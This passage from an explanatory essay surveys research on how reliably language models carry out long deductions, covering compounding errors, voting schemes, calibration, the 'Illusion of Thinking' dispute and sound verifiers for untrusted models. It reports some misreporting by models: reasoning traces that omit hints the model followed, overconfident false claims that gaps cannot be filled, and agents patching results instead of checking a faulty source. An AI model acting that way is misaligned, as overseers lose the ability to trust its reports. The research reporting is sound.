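Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested whether the models had simply not mastered these inferences. For nine of the strongest models, they picked one faulty step from each proof in the eight hard families that contained a logical error, and asked the model that had written it whether the step was valid. The models rejected all 928 steps and gave suitable counterexamples, so they weren't just saying no to everything. When asked to rate the difficulty of each judgment from 1 (trivial) to 5, they gave average ratings between 1.15 and 1.74.

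To measure this inconsistency, the researchers define an epistemic stability index. Let x be the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model rejects when it judges the step separately. The index is

1 − log(1 + 5x) / log 6

The index equals 1 if there are no such proofs and 0 if all proofs are of this kind. The logarithm makes it fall quickly at first, so even a small amount of inconsistency lowers it noticeably.

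| Model | Proofs with a rejected step, out of 300 | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |

About 19 per cent of GPT-5.2's proofs conflict with its own judgments. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the chance at nearly 40 per cent because they read the model's index of 0.62 as a probability, which it is not, since its formula includes a logarithm. Likewise, an index below 0.5 doesn't mean that most of a model's proofs are inconsistent, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show.

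The finding still holds after this correction. The models can judge these steps correctly, but they don't do so consistently while writing a long proof. A person who believed that "A16 or A15" gives A15 would make the mistake everywhere. An inconsistent error is also easier to fix, because the same model or a program would catch it by rechecking each step.

The second look has to take one step at a time, though, because a model that never misjudges a step in isolation can still miss a faulty one among a hundred others. The researchers also gave the models finished proofs from the same families, including 53 in which they had planted an error. To get credit, a model had to point to the faulty line. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 88 per cent of the faulty proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 for 75 per cent and GPT-5.2 for 64 per cent. GPT-5.2 also wrongly reported errors in about 12 per cent of the correct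 proofs.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Users could ignore a model's doubtful answers if its confidence ratings showed which ones were likely to be wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested such ratings on the chains of equations. Each expression in a chain is derived from the previous one by applying one or two given equations, and the researchers removed an average of about 12 steps per chain. The model had to supply the missing steps or declare that the gap couldn't be filled, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. A model is well calibrated if its answers are right more often when its confidence is higher, and as often as that confidence implies.

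Many of the models were badly calibrated, and overconfidence was the most common fault. Only 7 of the 200 gaps were impossible to fill, but DeepSeek-V3 labelled 156 as impossible and DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled 157, with a median confidence of 4 when they were wrong. The reason they gave was often that the problem was too complex to finish, which is a reason to be unsure, not to conclude that no solution exists. Stronger models tended to be better calibrated, but the researchers warn against relying on a simple confidence threshold to filter answers.

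### The same mistake in three tests

The false claims about gaps and the bias towards "satisfiable" both resemble the false "unprovable" answers in the Prolog test. When a solver tests entailment, "satisfiable" means that the conclusion doesn't follow. In all three tests, many models that had failed to find a derivation reported that there was none.

GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected a valid theorem even when it had to write a proof. It returned an empty proof and an assignment of truth values that supposedly made the premises true and the conclusion false. No such assignment exists for a valid theorem, and a program could have tested this one instantly.

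Forward chaining on Horn rules is complete, so it can justifiably answer "no" when it runs out of new conclusions. A model that has covered only part of a large program can't justify that answer, and it would be more honest to say that it didn't find a proof. OpenAI's o3 sometimes said roughly that in ProofGrid, leaving the proof out and explaining that the problem was too complex. None of the prompts for the Prolog and satisfiability problems offered such an option, so some of the bias may come from forcing models to choose between two answers.

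### How much a depth limit means

The greatest depth at which a model still reasons reliably, about 16 for GPT-5.5 on the Prolog problems, depends on what counts as a step. *Certify What You Plant* reports that the average number of unavoidable steps in its problems falls from 11.1 to 8.7 when some pairs of rules merge into one. In one ProofGrid problem, the longest path in a theorem prover's derivation has 12 steps, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models all found the same direct proof with eight steps in total.

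The limit also varies with the kind of problem. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), a Claude model was right 55 per cent of the time when following 50 symbolic links in a row. On the benchmark's social logic problems, five models failed 1,953 of 2,000 attempts, and every model except Claude scored close to zero beyond five steps. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, and found that performance dropped sharply at a different size for different kinds. Reaching a depth of 16 on Prolog programs is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a contract or a proof by cases.

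The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, is vastly longer than anything in these tests, but it was produced under very different conditions. Lean rejected every faulty step and Claude could try again, whereas the models in these tests had one attempt and no feedback. The proof was also divided into many thousands of files, so nobody had to hold all of it in view at once. If models mostly fail through slips they can recognise, as ProofGrid suggests, then a checker that points out each slip should help them a great deal.

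The scores are also ageing quickly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested three successive versions of Google's Gemini, which came out within about a year.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit faults | 36% | 62% | 94% |
| Eight hard families | 33% | 38% | 72% |
| Three axioms and one rule | 12% | 23% | 71% |
| Gaps in chains of equations | 40% | 62% | 82% |

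Models have improved so much between versions that the Prolog results for models from April 2026 probably understate what later models can do, and the satisfiability results for GPT-5 almost certainly do. But progress has been less even than the table suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on short proofs but scored 80 points lower on circuit faults, so a model's success on one kind of deduction is a poor predictor of its success on another.

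## Whether small errors add up over a long chain

A model that gets 99 steps in 100 right might almost never complete a chain of 1,000 steps without an error. In March 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used this to argue against today's language models in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, based on the text so far.) PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* gives the reasoning from his seminar slides. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

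### The length at which success falls to one half

For deduction, the natural unit is an inference step. If p is the step accuracy, the chance of getting two steps right in a row is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is p^n. To find the length at which success falls to one half, we set p^n = 0.5 and take logarithms, which gives n ln(p) = ln(0.5), or

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
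|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Here n counts every step the conclusion relies on, so it can be much larger than the proof depth. A full derivation for the deepest Prolog problems applies about 2,400 rules, and a model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete one without an error 9 per cent of the time.

The same formula also implies that a small gain in step accuracy can greatly extend the chains a model completes, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the chains ten times as long.

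Both readings assume that every step has the same probability of error, whatever happened at the other steps, and that nothing corrects an error once the model has made it. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth after a mistake.

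Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and proposes testing the assumptions. In his alternative, a model is either on track or off track, and when off track it has some chance of recovering at each step. If it slips with probability 1 per cent and recovers with probability 10 per cent, it will be on track about 91 per cent of the time (10/11), however long the chain. Under the original formula, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps is 0.004 per cent.

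A model can also complete more long chains when its errors are not independent. Suppose it never errs on half of its problems and has a step accuracy of 98 per cent on the rest. Its average step accuracy is 99 per cent, but it completes half of all 1,000-step chains. But if one mistake makes the next more likely, a model may do worse than its accuracy on first steps suggests.

### A dispute over four puzzles

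*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported what looked like a dramatic case of compounding errors. The researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could vary, and a simulator checked every move. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The other puzzles were River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and Blocks World, in which the player restacks blocks.

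The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small versions of the puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. Close to that size they also started writing shorter reasoning traces, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. On Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same size even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have limited ability to carry out exact computation and follow logical steps.

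The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and was written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It argues that the experiment partly measured how much text a model can or will output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Some models stopped early with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In River Crossing, the versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but models still scored zero for not solving them. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

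Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response, removing the Tower of Hanoi results with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing results with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the output limit, and with eight disks their first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks and attributes this to models choosing to stop early, but that can't explain a wrong move at move 40. In River Crossing, most models failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

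As for the programs, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models' training data probably includes standard solutions to these puzzles. They compare asking for a program to a student asking to use software in an exam on integration by hand.

The two sides are mostly describing different abilities. A model that can write the program evidently knows the method in some sense, so its failure to list the moves is weak evidence that it can't work out what to do. But a long proof requires carrying out every step, which these models could not do reliably without tools.

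The puzzle results also fit the compounding formula poorly. If the error rate per move were constant and half of all attempts had gone wrong by move 40, about 58 per cent would get through 31 moves without an error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, so its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

Randomness in picking tokens was not the main cause of the errors either. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks even when the researchers switched that randomness off, so that it always chose the most probable token. With the randomness on, it solved 18 per cent of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

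### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to test how well models carry out a plan they are given. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models they tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn when answering directly. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

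Under the formula, this would mean a step accuracy of about 95.5 per cent, well below its accuracy on the first turn. Sinha and colleagues measured whether each update was right given the model's previously reported total, so that an old mistake wouldn't count twice, and found that this accuracy fell as the turns went on. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when that was their only task, but they had trouble when they also had to keep the total up to date.

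The decline might have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models were still nearly perfect, so length hardly affected them. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum.

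Qwen3 models that wrote a reasoning trace did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards solving the task, which may weaken the tendency to follow earlier errors with more errors. Second, these models don't see their traces from earlier turns, and they worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the text also helped the models that wrote no traces. Telling models to check their earlier totals was less successful, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

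In the last experiment, each model received all the words in a single turn, and the researchers looked for the longest list it could sum correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. When answering directly, even very large models failed beyond six words. With a trace, the differences between models were surprisingly large. The last column below shows the step accuracy each result would require under the compounding formula.

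| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 got five times as far as Claude 4 Sonnet, although its implied accuracy per step was only 0.04 percentage points higher. These figures are from 2025. The task is easier than a chain of deductions in one respect, because a model can add up a list in any order or in separate groups.

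Newer models can still lose accuracy as a task gets longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra's score was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line software for coding agents. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of over 1,500 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) similarly report that the software around a model often limits the length of the tasks it can complete more than the model does.

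### No single error rate

Over a long task, error rates can change differently for different kinds of step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without a trace, process a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, it made no mistakes with the counter in 8,000 steps, and its additions stayed about equally accurate. But the rate of first mistakes in recognising old codes rose from about 1 in 500 steps in the first half to 1 in 90 in the second.

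Part of the increase came from the test's design, because codes from 150 or 300 records earlier could only reappear late in the run. Recognising codes from 5 or 40 records back did not get harder as the run went on. But a late step in a long proof may also need a conclusion from hundreds of steps earlier.

The counter had been perfect, but it went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. The additions were hardly affected. In a separate experiment, he added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own answers, and the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When an outside program stated the true count before each record, the model returned to it within two steps every time. A wrong value can therefore persist when nothing contradicts it, but outside information can easily correct it.

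Mistakes also persist in more realistic work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes AI agents that reuse a faulty table or a wrong assumption as if it were correct, then patch the later results instead of checking the source. The outcome can be internally consistent but wrong. A false intermediate conclusion has the same effect in a proof, because every later step may follow from it correctly.

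In an experiment with the MD5 algorithm, the errors were not random. MD5 scrambles a text into a 128-bit code through 64 rounds of arithmetic, and nobody can guess the result without doing the rounds. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) used exact programs for the arithmetic. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to call them in the right order and carry four large numbers from round to round, which took 196 dependent calls. With the service that worked best, the model got the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code. Another 71 sessions produced none, though some were development runs that the researchers cut short.

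If we count only the 34 completed runs, the formula implies a step accuracy of about 99.75 per cent. But in seven of the longer runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds, going straight from round 39 to round 48. Independent errors would hardly ever coincide like that, so the model seems to have had a systematic tendency to skip those rounds.

Removing earlier text helped on the running sums but hurt on the MD5 task. When Pai and Xian withheld the model's earlier reasoning from later calls, its success rate collapsed. The latest total is all the next sum needs from the earlier text, whereas the MD5 calls apparently relied on the model's earlier notes.

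### What a vote can correct

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer can often correct random errors. Suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability e, independently each time. The majority of three answers is wrong if exactly two are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are. The probability of a wrong majority is therefore 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

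| Error of one answer | Error of a majority of three |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% |

If each step has a 1 per cent error rate, taking a majority of three votes at every step raises the chain length at which success falls to one half from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the work. If the error rate is 60 per cent, voting makes things worse, and a majority of 11 is wrong 75 per cent of the time. More generally, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) state in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* that adding votes drives the error towards zero exponentially fast if the voters are right somewhat more often than chance and their errors are independent.

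Sinha and colleagues took repeated answers from one model, Gemma3 12B, at each turn and had them vote. Voting barely helped, and its gains did not come close to those from a reasoning trace. A possible reason is that the same model, given the same text, may well repeat the same mistake.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported that a system using GPT-4.1 mini had solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini is a small language model that writes no long reasoning trace.

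1. For each move, it called the model afresh with the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returned one move and the resulting position.
3. The system discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong.
4. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and then passed the winning position to the next call.

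If there are only two possible answers, a vote of this kind picks the right one with probability p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³). With a step accuracy p of 99.9 per cent, roughly what the model achieved, voting reduces the error per move from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. The chance of completing all the moves correctly is then 99.9 per cent, compared with about 1 in 10^456 without voting. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. At this accuracy, increasing the lead by one vote makes an error about 1,000 times rarer, so a task 1,000 times as long can be completed with the same chance of success by requiring a lead of four instead of three.

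This result disproves the claim that language models must fail on very long tasks. The model's errors were independent enough for voting to remove them. In an earlier trial, the model tried each of 10,000 random moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. But the full run also showed signs of systematic error. The first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

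The run is much weaker evidence about whether the model can sustain a long deduction by itself, because the researchers supplied the strategy and an ordinary program kept track of the position. The model never faced more than one step at a time. ProofWriter's iterative version divided the work in a similar way. The run also needed over three million calls to a model, for a puzzle that a short program can solve. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle as a test of reliability, and they leave open which real problems can be divided into small enough steps.

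### Steps that voting makes worse

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checker Jumping, again with the strategy in the prompt and a separate call for each step. The solutions are far shorter than a million moves, but voting became unreliable and then failed as the number of checkers grew. With 11 checkers of each colour, which takes 143 moves, o4-mini succeeded in 76 per cent of runs with voting. With 12 it succeeded in 16 per cent, and with 13, which takes 195 moves, it always failed.

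This was because the errors were concentrated on a few steps. The model got most steps right nearly every time, but on some it was wrong in more than half of its attempts, so adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. GPT-5.2 also had such steps in puzzles with 15 or more checkers of each colour. Most of the mistakes came from copying the board after a move, not from choosing the move. In a long row of identical letters, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. This problem doesn't arise in Tower of Hanoi because every disk has its own number.

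The average error per step can be misleading when a chain has a single hard step. If a model gets 194 of 195 steps right every time and the remaining one wrong 60 per cent of the time, its average error per step is only 0.3 per cent.

| Method | Success predicted from the average | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 55% | 40% |
| Majority of three at each step | 99% | 35% |

Because the errors are concentrated, the prediction is somewhat too high for single attempts and useless for voting. Knowing whether voting will work requires the error rate on the worst step.

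Pushkin and Abbé's partial remedy, LEAD, first asks the model for the next step several times and accepts the answer if all the attempts agree. If they don't, it has the model write out the next eight steps, starting both from the current position and from the one before. LEAD then discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and counts the answers the remaining sequences give for the disputed step. On one hard step with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that step, 74 per cent of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier.

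With LEAD, o4-mini succeeded in all runs with 11 checkers of each colour, 56 per cent with 12 and 76 per cent with 13. Most of the gain came from combining sequences with different starting points, which makes their errors less alike. LEAD's weakness is its first stage, which does not catch a wrong answer if the model gives it every time. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers of each colour, the researchers had to sample 70 answers per step to make such unanimous mistakes rarer, and LEAD then used about 20 times as many tokens as simple voting.

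The hard steps also mostly differed between models, so a vote among several models might avoid many of these failures. Pushkin and Abbé suggest such a vote but did not test it.

### Exact programs and human proofs

Ordinary computers also depend on error correction. As Meyerson and colleagues note, single bits in memory and in transmitted data change by accident all the time, and error-correcting codes let programmers ignore this. A program for forward chaining can therefore apply its rule a million times with practically no risk of a random slip. It can still have a bug, but a bug is a systematic error, so running three copies of the program would not help. For example, every copy of Lean's faulty kernel would have accepted the false proof about the Collatz conjecture. An independent checker helps because it is less likely to have the same bug, just as voting works better with different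 models because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Exact checking can also work where voting fails, because the right answer only has to turn up once and doesn't have to be the most common one. If a model gets a step wrong 60 per cent of the time and a checker rejects every wrong attempt, the model needs two and a half attempts on average, and it will fail ten times in a row only 0.6 per cent of the time. A chain of 1,000 such steps would take about 2,500 attempts, although its chance of success without a checker is practically zero. This calculation assumes that the attempts vary. A model that always makes the same mistake on a step will never complete that step, but the checker will stop it from building on the mistake. In a real proof, the checker may also accept valid steps that don't help reach the conclusion, so the model may have to go back more than one step.

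People also make mistakes in long proofs. If each of the roughly 15,000 pages in the original classification of the finite simple groups had a 99.9 per cent chance of being flawless, the chance that every page was flawless would be about 3 in 10 million. A team that rewrote the proof in Lean did find mistakes, but the theorem still held.

The compounding formula can give the probability that a proof has no flaws, which is much lower than the probability that its conclusion is right or that somebody can repair the proof. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik give the example of a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The numbers are 2k and 2j, and the proof contains the false step 2k + 2j = 2(k + j + 1). Replacing k + j + 1 with k + j makes the whole proof valid.

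Someone has to find an error before it can be repaired. Mathematicians can rely on referees, colleagues who build on the result and, increasingly, proof assistants. Models working alone can only recheck their own work, and Chen and colleagues list among the field's important findings that this doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside information. Rechecking can catch careless slips, such as the faulty steps that models rejected in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's test when judging each step separately. But in Checker Jumping, the models got the hard steps wrong even when they had no other steps to do, and asking again mostly produced the same mistake.

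## What a probability of being right is worth

Suppose a model answers that E follows from the premises, and its developer says it is right with probability 0.99. There is no chance in the question itself, because the premises either entail E or they don't. The 0.99 could mean any of these:

- **A share of problems.** If somebody draws problems from a certain source, the model answers 99 per cent of them correctly.
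- **A share of runs.** If somebody asks the model this one question many times, 99 per cent of its answers are right.
- **A degree of confidence.** Somebody, or the model, is as sure of this answer as of drawing a white ball from a bag with 99 white balls and one black one.

Developers usually measure the share of problems a model solves. Two models can both score 99 per cent on that measure but fail in different ways. One might get each problem wrong in one run out of a hundred, while the other might always fail on the same one problem in a hundred. A majority vote over repeated answers corrects most of the first model's errors but none of the second's. Developers can't distinguish the two models if they ask each question only once.

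A degree of confidence is hard to test on a single answer. One has to collect many answers given with a confidence of, say, 0.99 and count how many are right, which again gives the share of problems answered correctly.

### Where the chance comes from

Some widely trusted programs also have a probability of error. Software that creates encryption keys needs large prime numbers and commonly finds them with the Miller–Rabin test. To test the number 91, the program picks a random base from 1 to 90, raises it to the power 45 and keeps the remainder after division by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would always be 1 or 90. (For some numbers, the program also has to square the result a few times.)

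With base 2 the remainder is 57, so 91 is not prime. With base 10 the remainder is 90, as it would be for a prime, so this base is misleading. Eighteen of the 90 bases mislead in this way. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that at most a quarter of the bases mislead for any odd number that isn't prime. If the program picks k bases independently, the probability that all of them mislead is therefore at most 4^(−k), which is less than one in a million for ten bases.

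This bound holds for every number, even one an enemy chose to fool the test, because the program picks its bases at random and the enemy can't influence them. If the program always used the same few bases, somebody could look for a non-prime that passes the test for all of them.

The bound applies to the probability that a non-prime passes, not to the probability that a number that has passed is not prime. For example, if somebody tests only non-primes, every number that passes is wrongly accepted as prime.

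A network's measured accuracy estimates how likely it is to be right on a problem drawn at random. A user has one particular problem, and no theorem limits how often the model is wrong on it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90 per cent on algebra tests, but he can infer little from this about whether his question is among the 10 per cent it gets wrong.

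### What 3,000 correct answers support

Suppose a model solves 3,000 test problems without a failure. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)^3000. That chance is just under 5 per cent when r is 0.1 per cent, and lower when r is higher. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. More generally, n tests without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n.

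| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,048,576, the bound for ten Miller–Rabin bases | About 3.1 million |

Measuring accuracy takes more work when the model makes some mistakes. The number of test problems an auditor needs to measure it within a margin g grows with 1/g², so halving the margin takes four times as many. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) prove in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* that help from the model's owner can't reduce this number unless the accuracy is close to 0 or 100 per cent. The owner's help can reduce the number of answers the auditor has to grade, which then grows only with 1/g, even if the owner may be lying. If the auditor and the owner grade differently, the method works only for margins more than twice their average disagreement.

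All these calculations assume that the test problems are drawn independently from the same source as the problems the model will later face. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when this assumption fails. They trained small transformers on artificial word problems with up to 15 operations, such as working out how many organs a salt marsh contains from the number of manatees in it and the number of organs in each manatee.

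On 4,096 new problems of these sizes, accuracy rounded to 100.0 per cent, which means at most two failures and supports a failure rate below about 0.15 per cent. This bound is correct, but it applies only to the original mix of problems. On problems with 23 operations, the failure rate was 42 per cent. Even within the original mix, it was 1.2 per cent on problems with exactly 15 operations, which must have been rare for average accuracy to stay so high.

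The bound may not hold when an adversary chooses the problems, even if the problems are no deeper. If a model fails on one problem in 1,000, someone who wants a wrong answer can find one by trying about 1,000 different problems on average. If the model fails on that problem consistently, they can then submit it every time.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A system may be more useful if it answers only when it is likely to be right. Models have been overconfident on proof tasks, so a model's own confidence rating is often a poor guide. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) instead uses a second model, the verifier, to check the first, the prover. The prover gives an answer and supports it with three to five smaller claims, and the verifier questions the weakest of these. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

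The researchers tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. With GPT-5.4 as the prover and GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier, the system reported 43 per cent of its answers and withheld the rest. Of the reported answers, 97.6 per cent were right, compared with about 63 per cent of those withheld. The verifier was therefore clearly selecting better answers, but the system left more than half of the questions unanswered.

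But 97.6 per cent is an average over questions of this kind. Two of the 85 reported answers were wrong, and nothing distinguished them from the correct ones. With so few answers, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true accuracy is at least about 93 per cent.

### Reading the reasoning trace

Unlike an average, a reasoning trace seems to offer evidence about the particular answer. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the trace is faithful and whether it is valid. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer, and treats validity separately. A trace can faithfully reflect a bad argument, or give a valid derivation of an answer the model reached in some other way.

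Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the hint changes the answer but does not appear in the trace, the trace is missing something that determined the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews such tests, including one from 2025 by Chen and colleagues, and reports that models frequently follow hints that do not appear in their traces. It also cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to perform well.

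Models also often keep writing out reasoning after they have committed to an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine open-weight models to estimate when each committed to an answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the trace. Across seven benchmarks, the most common mismatch was a trace that continued after the model had committed. The estimate may miss commitments that a model stores in a more complicated form.

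This evidence is less worrying for long deductions than for short questions. A model that can't reach a deep conclusion in one pass has to use its trace, so the trace probably contains much of the model's actual reasoning, though that reasoning may still be wrong. Puduppully and colleagues could check this exactly, because a program could identify which quantities each step of their word problems should use.

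On problems of the sizes used in training, right answers nearly always came with valid traces. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6 per cent of the right answers had invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces had correct form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities at some step, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the error. Luck may explain some of the right answers, since about 15 per cent of the problems have the answer 0, and multiplying by 0 gives 0 even after earlier mistakes.

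The researchers also trained a model on traces in which 10 per cent of the tokens had been shuffled. It solved 60.1 per cent of the 23-operation problems, slightly more than the 58.0 per cent solved by the model trained on clean traces, but none of the traces it wrote passed the check. A trace can therefore help a model even if nobody could follow it as a derivation. These models were very small and learned from fixed examples, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's reasoning models. The researchers also point out that a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally.

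For a single deduction, the user needs a valid derivation, which establishes its conclusion even if the model picked the answer first and wrote the argument afterwards. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict what the model will do on the next problem. But a valid derivation helps only if someone can tell that it is valid, and a program is the best way to check hundreds of lines.

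### A verifier that no prover can fool

Amit and colleagues generalized this idea in what they call Self-Proving Models. Their work builds on interactive proofs, introduced in the 1980s, in which a verifier with limited time queries a powerful but untrusted prover. The guarantees for the verifier and the model are of different kinds.

1. People write a verifier for one task and prove that it is sound. If an answer is wrong, the verifier accepts it with probability at most s, for every problem and every prover, however clever or dishonest. As in Miller–Rabin, any chance of a wrong acceptance that remains comes from the verifier's own random choices.
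2. They also prove that it is complete, which here means that some honest prover can always convince it of the right answer.
3. Training produces a model that answers problems and tries to convince the verifier. Nobody can prove that it will succeed on every problem, so researchers measure how often it does on problems from some source.
4. A user runs the verifier on the one answer in hand. If that answer is wrong, it has at most probability s of getting through, because the proof of soundness assumed nothing about the model or where the problem came from.
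5. If the verifier rejects the answer, the user learns much less. The answer may be wrong, or it may be right with a faulty proof.

On problems deeper than those in training, the model may convince the verifier less often, but s stays the same. The system then rejects more answers, whereas an unchecked model would give more wrong ones. Paradise (2026), one of the researchers, adds in the lecture *Self-Proving Models* that a model that convinces the verifier on at least 96 per cent of problems must be right on at least 96 per cent minus s.

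Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and a proof consists of two more numbers, 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 6 divides both 30 and 42. Any number that divides both must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. Every sum of multiples of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6, so no proof could succeed if the model answered 3, and s is zero here.

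| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and the steps that lead to the proofs | 98.6% | 96.0% |

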